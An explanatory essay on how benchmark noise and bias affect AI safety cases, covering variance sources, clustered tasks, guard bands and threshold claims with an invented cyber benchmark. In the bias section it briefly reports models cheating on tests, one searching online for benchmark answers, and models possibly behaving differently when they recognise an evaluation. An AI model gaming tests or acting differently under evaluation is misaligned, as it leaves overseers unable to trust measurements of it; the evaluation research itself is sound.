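# Measurement noise in AI safety cases: how benchmark uncertainty reaches the safety claim and what the argument should do about it

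## Where a benchmark score enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The people who build or run the system write it before a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor or put a product on sale. A reviewer looks for flaws in it, and then a board or a regulator decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) proposed the same procedure for the most capable AI systems. Under this proposal, the developer has to explain why the test results show that the system is safe enough. The results alone are not a safety case, nor is proof that the developer followed good practice. The reader presumes that the system is unsafe until the explanation convinces them otherwise.

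With AI, many of those results are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. An evaluator runs a model on the items and gets a score. If the evaluator repeats the test the next day, the score often changes slightly. The change may be harmless or it may invalidate the argument, depending on what the developer has concluded from the score.

### Where the practice comes from

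Safety cases developed in British heavy industry, starting with the nuclear sector. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires every plant to hold a licence, and Wilkinson (2002) notes in *Safety Cases* that an adequate safety case is one of the standard conditions. Chemical works followed, after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and a 1976 disaster at Seveso in Italy prompted a European directive. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men in 1988. The first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry was that operators should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation (Thompson and Taylor 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations put this into practice in 1992, and the British safety regulator, HSE, published an early review of them in 1995, *An interim evaluation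 of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*.

A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, described the aircraft's safety case as a large amount of paper declaring it safe when it clearly was not. The original manufacturers spent four years on the case and left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one. Haddon-Cave still thinks safety cases are invaluable when people use them properly. But he lists traps identified by the safety researcher Tim Kelly, including the "approximation to the truth", a case that ignores the rough edges. A safety case falls into this trap when it cites a benchmark score without its uncertainty, as if the score were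 a fixed property of the model.

### The parts of the argument

Writers of AI safety cases often use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot write working malware." Evidence is material from outside the argument that supports a claim, such as test results, expert reviews or audit records. An argument, in the notation's narrow sense, is the reasoning that links a claim to the smaller claims or evidence that support it. It can break a claim into parts (no risk from hazard A, none from hazard B) or replace it with a claim about something similar that is easier to test.

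Each of these two moves depends on a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the move to be sound. Splitting a risk into hazards is sound only if the list of hazards is complete, and using a set of exercises in place of real hacking is sound only if the exercises resemble it.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. An ordinary example is that another run of the benchmark might have given a different score. The case's author has to answer the defeater, reduce its force, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) states that if the doubt is serious and none of these works, the case has failed.

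### From cyber risk down to a score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest public example of a benchmark used in such an argument. It sets out an example argument that an AI system does not add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattack. This is an inability argument, in which the system is safe because it lacks the skill to do the harm, even with every safeguard switched off.

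The top-level claim is that the system, once deployed, poses "no unacceptable cyber risk", with no numerical limit attached. Goemans and colleagues chose this wording because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk limit for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to one would suggest more rigour than the field has. They split the claim into novel and conventional attacks. For novel attacks, which nobody can test for in advance, they rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline. For conventional attacks, they draw up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target.

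Their worked example concerns a "technical non-expert", say a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks, who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure such as energy or water supply. The claim is that the AI system cannot give this person the skills of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years in the profession.

No evaluator can test this on a working power grid, so the next step down is to proxy tasks, in this case capture-the-flag exercises, where the player must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Scoring is automatic because the player either retrieves the string or doesn't. Goemans and colleagues use one suite of exercises for finding weaknesses and another for exploiting them, and each suite has a score that marks the apprentice's level. The evaluator then chooses how to run the test (fully automated,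 automated with human help, or an experiment with human users). This produces a claim that a test can settle, namely that the AI system did not score higher than the apprentice baseline on the suite.

Each step down the argument adds side-claims. The risk models must cover the attacks that matter, the exercises must predict real hacking, and the testers must have drawn out everything the model can do. The baseline also needs support, ideally from an experiment in which people of known skill attempt the same exercises, though Goemans and colleagues warn that volunteers may lack the motives and constraints of real attackers. The baseline is itself a measurement, and another group of apprentices would have scored somewhat differently, so noise can affect both sides of the comparison at the bottom of the argument.

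For the result itself, they suggest independent reviews or secondary analyses to rule out material errors in how the evaluators ran or interpreted the test. A good reviewer can catch a miscount or a broken exercise, but checking one run's records will not reveal what a second run would have produced. The template has no separate place for that doubt, and they come close to acknowledging this in their conclusion. They write that their claims are binary and that the argument treats a claim as 100% true once the evidence is in. They suggest that later work attach probabilities to the claims and carry them up through the argument.

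*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the template from the perspective of traditional safety engineering. It objects that the template's claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. This matters for benchmarks because without such an argument, nobody has had to say how far the score can be trusted. The paper also objects that AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design.

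The example is also out of date. International AI Safety Report (2026) records that in 2025 an AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, so the developer of a leading model could hardly base its safety case on the model being less capable than an apprentice. A safety case for a weaker model, or one that sets a higher limit, would still move from a broad claim to a score and a limit in the same way.

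Companies often take this route without using the notation. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section headed "Claims and core argument", eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, and a list of limitations. It is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. Some of the supporting analysis is in the system cards Anthropic publishes with each model release, so a score in one document can support a conclusion in another. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and by November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the company's new processes.

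### What the test found and what it means

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby give the most careful account of the bottom of the argument, where evidence supports a claim. They developed their method with aircraft and nuclear systems in mind and introduced it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They ask for evidence that discriminates between a claim and its denial, and they ask authors to look for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) instead of waiting for critics to supply them.

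In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) bring evidence into the argument in two steps. The evidence first supports a measured claim, which only reports what the test found. The measured claim then supports a useful claim about the system. In their usual example, aircraft software, the measured claim is that the tests exercised the code to a specified degree, and the useful claim is that the software contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that might one day run by accident. Inferring the useful claim from the measured one requires a theory of testing and side-claims, such as that the engineers measured the compiled program and not its source text.

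They illustrate the gap between the two claims with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to put armour on its planes. On those that came back, it had counted 1.73 bullet holes per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines. The count was accurate, but it was a mistake to infer that the fuselage needed the armour, because the count covered only planes that had survived. It measured where a plane can take hits and still get home, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the places with no holes.

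An invented example shows the same two steps with a benchmark. A developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks, grouped into 20 families of 5, where the tasks in a family are variations on one kind of weakness. The measured claim is that the model solved 42 of the 100 tasks. The useful claim, which appears in the safety case, is that the model's ability is below 50%, a limit the developer set assuming an apprentice would solve about half. Ability here means the share of tasks of this kind that the model would solve on average, over repeated attempts and over all the tasks that could just as well have gone into the benchmark.

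How sure should an assessor be of the useful claim? Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula:

confidence in the useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in the side-claim

The first factor is the probability that the useful claim is true given that the measured claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby include no factor for the step from evidence to measured claim. They set that probability to 1 because the measured claim should simply state what the evidence is, but they add that an assessor can estimate it separately and multiply it in.

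A default of 1 is sensible for the systems they had in mind. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that classical safety cases depend on the same inputs producing the same outputs. If ordinary software passes a test once, it should pass when the test is repeated.

### When a second run gives another number

Suppose the developer in the invented example runs the benchmark again with the same model and tasks, and this time the model solves 51.

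Whether the measured claim is still true depends on its wording. "The model solved 42 of 100 tasks in the first run" is still true, but "The model scores 42% on this benchmark" now looks wrong, or at least in need of a margin. The narrow wording justifies a probability of 1, but it moves all the doubt into the second step, where the assessor must judge how likely it is that the model's ability is below 50%, given a score of 42% in one run. The broad wording keeps the doubt in the first step, so a probability of 1 is too high for that step.

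Either arrangement is acceptable. Suppose the assessor assigns 0.9 to the second step and 0.95 to the side-claim, which gives 0.855. If the measured claim is the broader one, that the model typically solves fewer than half of these tasks, and the assessor is only 90% sure of it, the extra factor lowers the result to about 0.77. A problem arises when a developer can defend only the narrow claim but the reader takes away the broad one, because the doubt then appears in neither step.

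Bloomfield and Rushby remark in passing that test campaigns count as evidence and individual tests do not. A campaign for ordinary software can consist of many different tests run once each, but a single pass through the tasks by an AI agent is one draw from a range of possible outcomes. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes how an agent that takes a different action early on can reach a completely different outcome, and notes that benchmarks typically report a single run or an average. It recommends running each task several times and reporting the variance, the worst case and the frequency of security-critical failures alongside the mean.

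A run is one pass through all the items of a benchmark, and its score is the share of items the model gets right. Measurement noise is variation in the score between repeated runs that should give the same result. It can come from the model's random choice of words or from the rest of the test setup. Bias is an error that shifts the score in the same direction every time.

Repeating a benchmark averages out noise but does not reduce bias. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* describes a case of upward bias in which an agent writes a faulty testing tool, the tool crashes, and the grader, which checks only for a crash, credits the agent with finding a flaw in the target. Downward bias is the greater worry when the safety case claims that a model's ability is low. If the testers gave the model poor instructions or withheld tools that a real attacker would have, every run will score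 too low, and averaging a thousand runs will give a precise estimate that is still too low.

The word "confidence" can also cause confusion, because statisticians and safety engineers use it differently. A 95% confidence interval is a range around a score, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. It accounts only for the noise that the statistician included in the calculation. Confidence in a claim is a degree of belief that the claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as a subjective probability, which assessors reach by judgement and preferably by consensus. An interval might therefore lie wholly below 50% while an assessor who suspects that poor instructions lowered the score is no more than 60% confident that the model's ability is below 50%.

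In that last sentence, the 50% is part of the claim and refers to how often the model solves tasks, while the 60% is outside the claim and measures belief in it. Bloomfield and Rushby call the corresponding methods internal and external assessment. They think it plausible to combine them by stating chance variation inside the claims and assessing doubt about the evidence from outside. In the invented example, the developer could claim that the model solves fewer than half the tasks in at least 95% of runs. A single run with 42 tasks solved cannot show this directly, so the developer would need either more runs or an explicit assumption about how much each task's outcome varies.

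## Why the same benchmark gives different scores

In the invented example, the developer used the same model and tasks for the run that scored 42 and the run that scored 51. The scores differed because the model picks each word partly at random from a list of likely ones. A different set of 100 tasks, a reworded instruction, another grader or a machine with less memory could also have changed the score.

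Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates luck in the answers from luck in the choice of tasks. Miller asks readers to suppose that a benchmark's questions are a random draw from an endless, unseen pool of similar questions. On each question the model has some true success rate p, which would emerge over many attempts. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and variances from independent sources add up. The variance of a single result has two parts:

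total variance = variance of p across tasks + average of p × (1 − p)

The item variance is the variance across tasks of p, the model's chance of solving a given task. Some tasks are harder than others, so a different sample of tasks would give a different score. The run variance is the average of p × (1 − p), and it arises because the model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two variances add up to s × (1 − s), where s is the overall score. For a score of 42%, the sum is 0.2436. Dividing that by 100 tasks and taking the square root gives a naive standard error of 4.9 percentage points. This is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one if the tasks are unrelated and nothing else about the test varies.

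Very different situations can produce the same 4.9 points of uncertainty. If the model always solves the same 42 tasks and never solves the other 58, every rerun gives 42, and the only uncertainty is whether another 100 tasks would have been easier or harder. If the model instead has a 42% chance of solving any given task, the choice of tasks doesn't matter, and reruns scatter around 42 with a standard deviation of 4.9. A single run cannot distinguish these cases, because both can produce 42 passes and 58 failures.

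### These tasks, or tasks like them

How much of this variation counts as error depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The first is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and the second is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Evaluators have to calculate them differently. The report fits a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is.

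If a claim is only about accuracy on a benchmark's own items, the choice of items adds no error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where the aim is to know those questions. A set of important unsolved problems would be another example. On most benchmarks, though, people care about the underlying ability. Wang criticises the error bars for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents (models that work through many steps using tools), because they are computed from reruns alone. Those error bars are fine for a claim about the tasks in Terminal-Bench but too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general.

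A safety case usually needs both a claim about the measured score and a claim about the model's ability. "On average the model solves fewer than half of these 100 tasks" is a measured claim, uncertain only because results vary between runs. The useful claim, that the model's hacking ability is below 50%, is also uncertain because a different set of tasks could give a different result. The error is therefore larger for the second claim, even with the same data.

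Nobody draws benchmark tasks at random from a pool. People write the tasks they can think of or collect them from old competitions. The standard error therefore describes how much scores would differ between benchmarks that similar people built in a similar way. It doesn't cover the difference between those benchmarks and real hacking. The side-claim that the exercises resemble real hacking still has to address that difference.

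### How much comes from the answers

Wang, a researcher at Meta, used millions of question-level results to compare more than 100,000 pairs of models. For each pair, Wang estimated the variance of the difference between the two scores and, where possible, split it into an item part and a run part. The total was predictable on most benchmarks, because the standard error of the difference was close to the naive standard error for one of the models alone.

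Run noise was usually larger than item noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, the item standard error was typically less than half the run standard error. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, it was about one sixth of the run standard error when Wang compared two models that had started from the same point and were still in training.

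A safety case can't use these ratios directly. When two models answer the same questions, hard questions tend to be hard for both, so most of the item variation cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models need to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable at the usual 5% level if the evaluator ignores the pairing, but only 2 to 4 points if the evaluator uses pairing and repeated answers. A model measured against a fixed limit of 50% has no second set of scores to subtract, so its item variation remains in full. If the limit came from apprentices who had attempted the same 100 tasks, the developer could subtract task by task and recover some of the benefit, as long as the same tasks are hard for people and the model.

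Wang's theory of task difficulty is more useful here. It assumes that success rates follow a U-shaped distribution, Beta(p, 1 − p), in which the model almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. This distribution fits the measured success rates well, and it implies that run variance is half of the total. In the invented example, the standard deviation is then 3.5 points for reruns on the same tasks and 4.9 points for the difference between two reruns. The gap between 42 and 51 is about 1.8 standard deviations. A gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time, which is uncommon but not a reason to suspect a fault.

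Agents seem to be about as noisy as this theory predicts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports on 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by three models in two scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it act. The single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, the setting at which the model always takes the most likely next word. Wang's curve gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points for a model that solves half of 500 tasks.

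Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to get steadier scores. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that run noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, while the total noise was about the same. Miller shows why with true-or-false questions. If the model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12. At temperature zero, each rate rounds to 0 or 1, and the variance triples to 1/4. If the rates instead run from one third to 1, the rounding raises the average score from 67% to 75%, so lowering the temperature removes some noise but adds bias. Miller advises leaving the temperature alone unless the evaluator wants to measure the model at the low setting.

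To estimate run variance, an evaluator repeats the benchmark, computes the variance for each task separately, and averages the results. Using the standard deviation of the overall scores instead wastes most of the data. In Wang's example with 100 tasks and 5 runs, the variance of the estimate from overall scores is about 500 times that of the task-by-task estimate. To estimate item variance, the evaluator takes the variance of the per-task averages and subtracts the run noise left in them. Without the subtraction, the estimate can be badly wrong when runs are few. With five answers per question on MATH500, Wang's uncorrected estimate of the item variance between two models was off by about 70%, and adding questions did not reduce the error.

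### Prompts, graders and machines

Everything so far assumes that the prompt, the grader and the computer stay fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives each of them a share of the variance. The method starts with a pilot study in which the evaluator combines the items with several prompt wordings and several graders, repeating each combination a few times. A mixed-effects model, a form of regression, then works out how much variance comes from each factor. In a shortened form, with the computing setup as a separate term, the result is:

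variance of the score = items/N + runs/(N × K) + prompts/V + graders/J + setups/H

Each word stands for the variance from that source. N is the number of items, K the number of attempts at each item, V the number of prompt wordings, J the number of graders and H the number of setups. Messing's full formula also has terms for combinations of sources, such as a grader who is harsh only on certain items. Adding items or graders shrinks that term.

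| Source | How to estimate it | More items | More runs | What else reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Spread of average results across tasks | Shrinks | No change | Comparing two models on the same tasks |
| Random sampling of answers | Repeat each task with the same settings | Shrinks | Shrinks | Nothing further needed |
| Prompt wording | Repeat with several equivalent wordings | No change | No change | Averaging over wordings |
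| Grader | Several graders mark the same answers | No change | No change | Averaging over graders |
| Software and hardware | Repeat on several setups | No change | No change | Averaging over setups |

Messing tried the method on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which also funded the work. Four models answered 36 prompts, and three other language models judged whether the answers were safe. The judges rated 94% of the answers safe and disagreed mostly about the rest. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score. Disagreements over particular answers added 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the grading prompt added 12.4%. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. In this test and another on political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the full ones.

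Three judges are a small sample for estimating how much judges vary, but the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped any one of them. Messing also projected that using three judges and three prompt wordings would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the price. Increasing this to five wordings and eight repetitions of everything would cut the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the original price.

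The hacking exercises avoid most of the grader problem because a program checks for the hidden string. Graders matter more when the safety case makes a claim about behaviour, such as that a model refuses dangerous requests, because someone or something then has to judge each answer.

The effect of prompt wording varies widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, Messing's four wordings produced scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, and all the prompt-related terms together made up 2.7% of the variance. But in an experiment by Sclar and colleagues, which Messing cites, formatting choices alone changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. A developer can't take the right allowance for prompts from someone else's paper, which is a good reason to run the pilot.

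For agents, a large part of the setup is the harness, the software that supplies the instructions and tools and runs the agent's loop. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models under six harnesses. Some models did better under one harness and some under another, and this interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published error bars separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but once Messing allowed for the harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

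Computing resources also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on the same benchmark that kept the Claude model, harness and tasks fixed and changed only the computing resources. These increased in six steps, from a strict cap at each task's recommended memory and processor allowance to no cap. The score rose by 6 points, and the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

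Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Between the strict cap and three times the allowance, errors fell to 2.1% but the score barely moved, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above three times the allowance, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let the agent install large software packages and run heavy test suites, so it could solve tasks in ways that were impossible with less memory. SWE-bench tasks need less memory. When Anthropic ran 227 of them ten times each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the company's servers, but they have not measured this.

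Infrastructure problems sometimes prevent a model from being tested on every item. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. The 23 missing problems could account for anywhere from 0 to 4.6 percentage points of the full score.

### Why more items can make an interval less reliable

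An evaluator who uses only one prompt, one grader and one setup cannot measure the variance that comes from changing them. Adding test items then narrows the reported margin of error without reducing that variance.

Messing demonstrated this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three language models judged each match under five prompt wordings, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the truth. Messing then simulated an evaluator who used only one judge and one wording. With 100 matches, the naive 95% interval contained the truth about 95% of the time. With 2,000 matches, it contained the truth only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around one judge's verdicts. Intervals that included all the variance terms contained the truth at least 95% of the time, but they were somewhat too wide for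 this purpose because they also allowed for judges outside the panel.

The invented benchmark would behave the same way. Suppose its tasks are unrelated and the prompt, grader and harness together add a spread of 3 points. A naive 95% interval would contain the true ability 91% of the time with 100 tasks, 63% with 1,000 and 25% with 10,000. The estimate improves as tasks are added, with its real standard error falling from 5.8 points to 3.0, but the naive standard error falls to 0.5, which makes the interval much too narrow.

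### Tasks that come in families

The invented tasks are related, however. They come in 20 families of 5, and a model that can exploit one version of a weakness can probably exploit the other four. A hundred such tasks carry less information than a hundred unrelated ones. Survey statisticians, who have the same trouble when they interview several people from one household, correct for it with the design effect:

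design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tasks in a family and ρ is the correlation between the results of two tasks in the same family. Each task adds its own variance to the total, plus a covariance ρ times as large for each of the m − 1 other tasks in its family. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, which leaves the variance unchanged, and rises to m when ρ is 1, because a whole family then counts as a single task. With families of 5 and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The variance is then 2.2 times the naive figure, the 100 tasks give as much information as about 45 unrelated ones, and the standard error rises from 4.9 points to 7.3.

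A correlation of 0.3 between questions in the same family is realistic for some benchmarks. Miller measured the effect of clustering with Anthropic's models on MGSM, which consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Correcting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 points to 1.62, which implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.28. The standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but rose by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. A developer should estimate the correlation from its own results, and Miller's general formula also handles families of unequal size. Wang acknowledges leaving clustering out of the study.

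The last source of error in the example is the 3-point spread from prompt, grader and harness, which is close to what Messing found between harnesses. Because variances add, the full standard error is the square root of 7.3² + 3², or 7.9 points. Using Wang's curve for the run noise, the model's randomness accounts for about 12 of the total variance of 63 squared points, the choice of tasks and families for 41, and the setup for 9. Endless re-running would remove only the 12 and leave a standard error of 7.1 points.

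The kind of item the developer adds also matters. Another 300 tasks in 60 new families would bring the standard error down to 4.7 points, whereas 300 more variations on the existing 20 weaknesses would give a standard error of 7.1 points.

Clustering also matters for a recent result on cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the AI security startup Gray Swan tested models on 25 scenarios and found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated at 4.1%. Since 0.8% of 25 is a fifth of one scenario, the figure must come from repeated attempts at each. Suppose Astra made 40 attempts per scenario and cheated in 8 of the 1,000. The naive standard error would be 0.3 points, which is about right if the 8 cases fell in 8 different scenarios. If all 8 fell in the same scenario, the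 standard error is 0.8 points, as large as the rate itself, and a benchmark without that scenario would have recorded no cheating. Gray Swan warns that agents meet chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. Because this concern extends to situations beyond the 25 tested, the number of scenarios limits the precision however many attempts there were.

### Where noise shades into bias

Whether an error counts as noise or bias depends on what can vary between repetitions. If a developer's machines always enforce the strict memory cap from Anthropic's experiment, the cap lowers the score on every rerun, which is a bias. But when a reader compares results from ten laboratories with ten different setups, the same effect makes the scores vary and looks like noise.

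A workable rule is to count variation as noise if it comes from choices that a second competent team could make differently when repeating the test. An error that the second team would copy, or make again for the same reasons, is bias. For inability arguments, the fair comparison is with a generous setup, because a real attacker can rent a bigger machine and the average setup may be too weak. If the invented developer had used a strict cap and lost the same 6 points as Anthropic did, its score of 42% should have been 48%. This would be weak elicitation, meaning that the testers did not draw out all that the model can do.

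Messing excluded a fifth prompt wording from the MMLU study because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and every wording had to ask for the same answer format. The software cut off many of the replies to that prompt. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance to 70% and made a bias from a faulty prompt look like noise from the model's sensitivity to phrasing.

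Wrong answer keys look like a clear case of bias, since a faulty task gives the same faulty result each time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated pipeline flagged 27.4% of them as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so correct work fails, while others check so little that unfinished work passes. New tasks produced the same way would probably have similar faults, so replacing every task would not remove the bias. If 30 of the 100 hacking tasks were impossible to solve, the invented model would have solved 42 of the remaining 70, or 60%, which is well over the limit. In a real case, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, misconfigured a cyber task so that no model could solve it, and the model under test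 kept trying to cheat instead.

The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so they must have passed some of the tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Leaked answers may be part of the explanation. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, audited the benchmark and found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix rather than working it out in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor sealed off the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Leaks make models look more capable than they are, which makes an inability argument more cautious than it needs to be. But they weaken a safety case that relies on a model being good at something, such as finding security flaws before release.

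Some random errors always push the score in the same direction. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and searched for the answers online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Whether this happens in a given run is partly chance, so it adds noise. But an answer found this way can only raise the score, so it also raises the average, and repeating the benchmark averages out the noise without correcting that upward shift.

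Graders can also bias results in the other direction. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to spot cheating in the records of test runs, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Averaging over more runs would not correct this bias. AISI also checked the monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand, which gives an estimate of how much it misses. An evaluator can use such an estimate to correct the measured rate.

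Choosing which noisy score to report can also introduce bias. According to a study by Singh and colleagues, cited by Messing, a developer tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the top score. On Messing's 4,676 matches, picking the best of 27 would add 56 points to a model's rating on the site's Elo scale with a single judge and prompt, or 32 points when averaging over several. A developer making an inability argument would instead be tempted to report the lowest score. If the invented developer tried five setups whose scores had a standard deviation of 3 points and kept the lowest, the reported score would be 3.5 points too low on average.

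A model that recognises the test is the hardest case. UK AISI tested whether models sabotage safety research and found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted it unprompted, but it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. If a model recognises the test in only some runs, its behaviour may vary enough for the evaluator to notice. When it recognises the test every time, its results may be very consistent, and the standard error will be small even if the model behaves differently in ordinary use. Repeating the same test can't reveal this, so the evaluator has to make the test harder to distinguish from ordinary use and see whether the behaviour changes.

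## When a score is close enough to a limit to be unsafe to cite

A threshold claim is a claim that a score or an ability is below or above a stated limit. The invented developer makes one when it cites a score of 42% to claim that the model's ability is below 50%. Whether the 8-point gap is large enough depends on the measurement error. The gap is 1.6 times the naive standard error of 4.9 points, but only about equal to the full standard error of 7.9 points, which allows for related tasks and for the choice of prompt, grader and harness.

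The usual check is a one-sided 95% upper bound, a figure that would lie above the true ability in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the bound is the score plus 1.645 standard errors:

naive error: 42 + 1.645 × 4.9 = 50.1%

full error: 42 + 1.645 × 7.9 = 55.0%

The naive bound is a tenth of a point above the limit. If the model had solved one task fewer, the bound would have been 49.1%, and a developer using the naive error would have cited the score. With the full error, the model would have to score about 37% or lower for the developer to cite the result.

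An assessor may prefer to ask how probable the claim is. That requires a prior, a statement of how likely each level of ability seemed before the test. With a flat prior, which treats all levels as equally likely, the probability that the ability is below 50% is 95% using the naive error and 84% using the full error. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula multiplies the 84% by the assessor's confidence in the side-claim that the exercises resemble real hacking. If that confidence is 95%, confidence in the useful claim is about 80%.

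### What each mistake costs

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the example of a hypothetical 25% safety limit on a benchmark. A rule that compares the score alone with the limit would call a model harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%, though few people would.

Under such a rule, the developer may call a dangerous model safe or a safe model dangerous. In the invented example, a model with a true ability of 55% would score below 50%, and be called safe, about a quarter of the time. Calling a safe model dangerous delays a useful product or adds safeguards it doesn't need.

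A guard band is a margin between the limit and the highest score that the developer will accept. Its width should depend on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs R times as much as holding back a safe one. Citing the score then has the lower expected cost only if

P(ability is over the limit) < 1 / (1 + R)

The table applies this rule to the invented benchmark, with a flat prior and a standard error of 7.9 points.

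| Cost of a missed danger relative to a false alarm (R) | Largest acceptable chance of being over the limit | Guard band | Highest acceptable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none | 50.0% |
| 4 | 20% | 6.6 points | 43.4% |
| 9 | 10% | 10.1 points | 39.9% |
| 19 | 5% | 13.0 points | 37.0% |
| 99 | 1% | 18.4 points | 31.6% |

A developer that requires the customary 95% confidence has therefore judged, perhaps without noticing, that a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The score of 42% leaves a 16% chance that the model is over the limit. Citing it makes sense only if a missed danger is at most about 5 times as bad as a false alarm, which would be hard to defend when the danger is an attack on a water supply. The rule is crude because it treats missing a model at 51% as being as bad as missing one at 90%. A developer that can say how harm grows with ability should use that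 relationship instead.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has published limits of this kind. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August, promised quantitative thresholds. In December, its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) gave two numerical conditions for deployment. A model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone presses it to lie. It also had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. xAI attached no interval or margin to either number.

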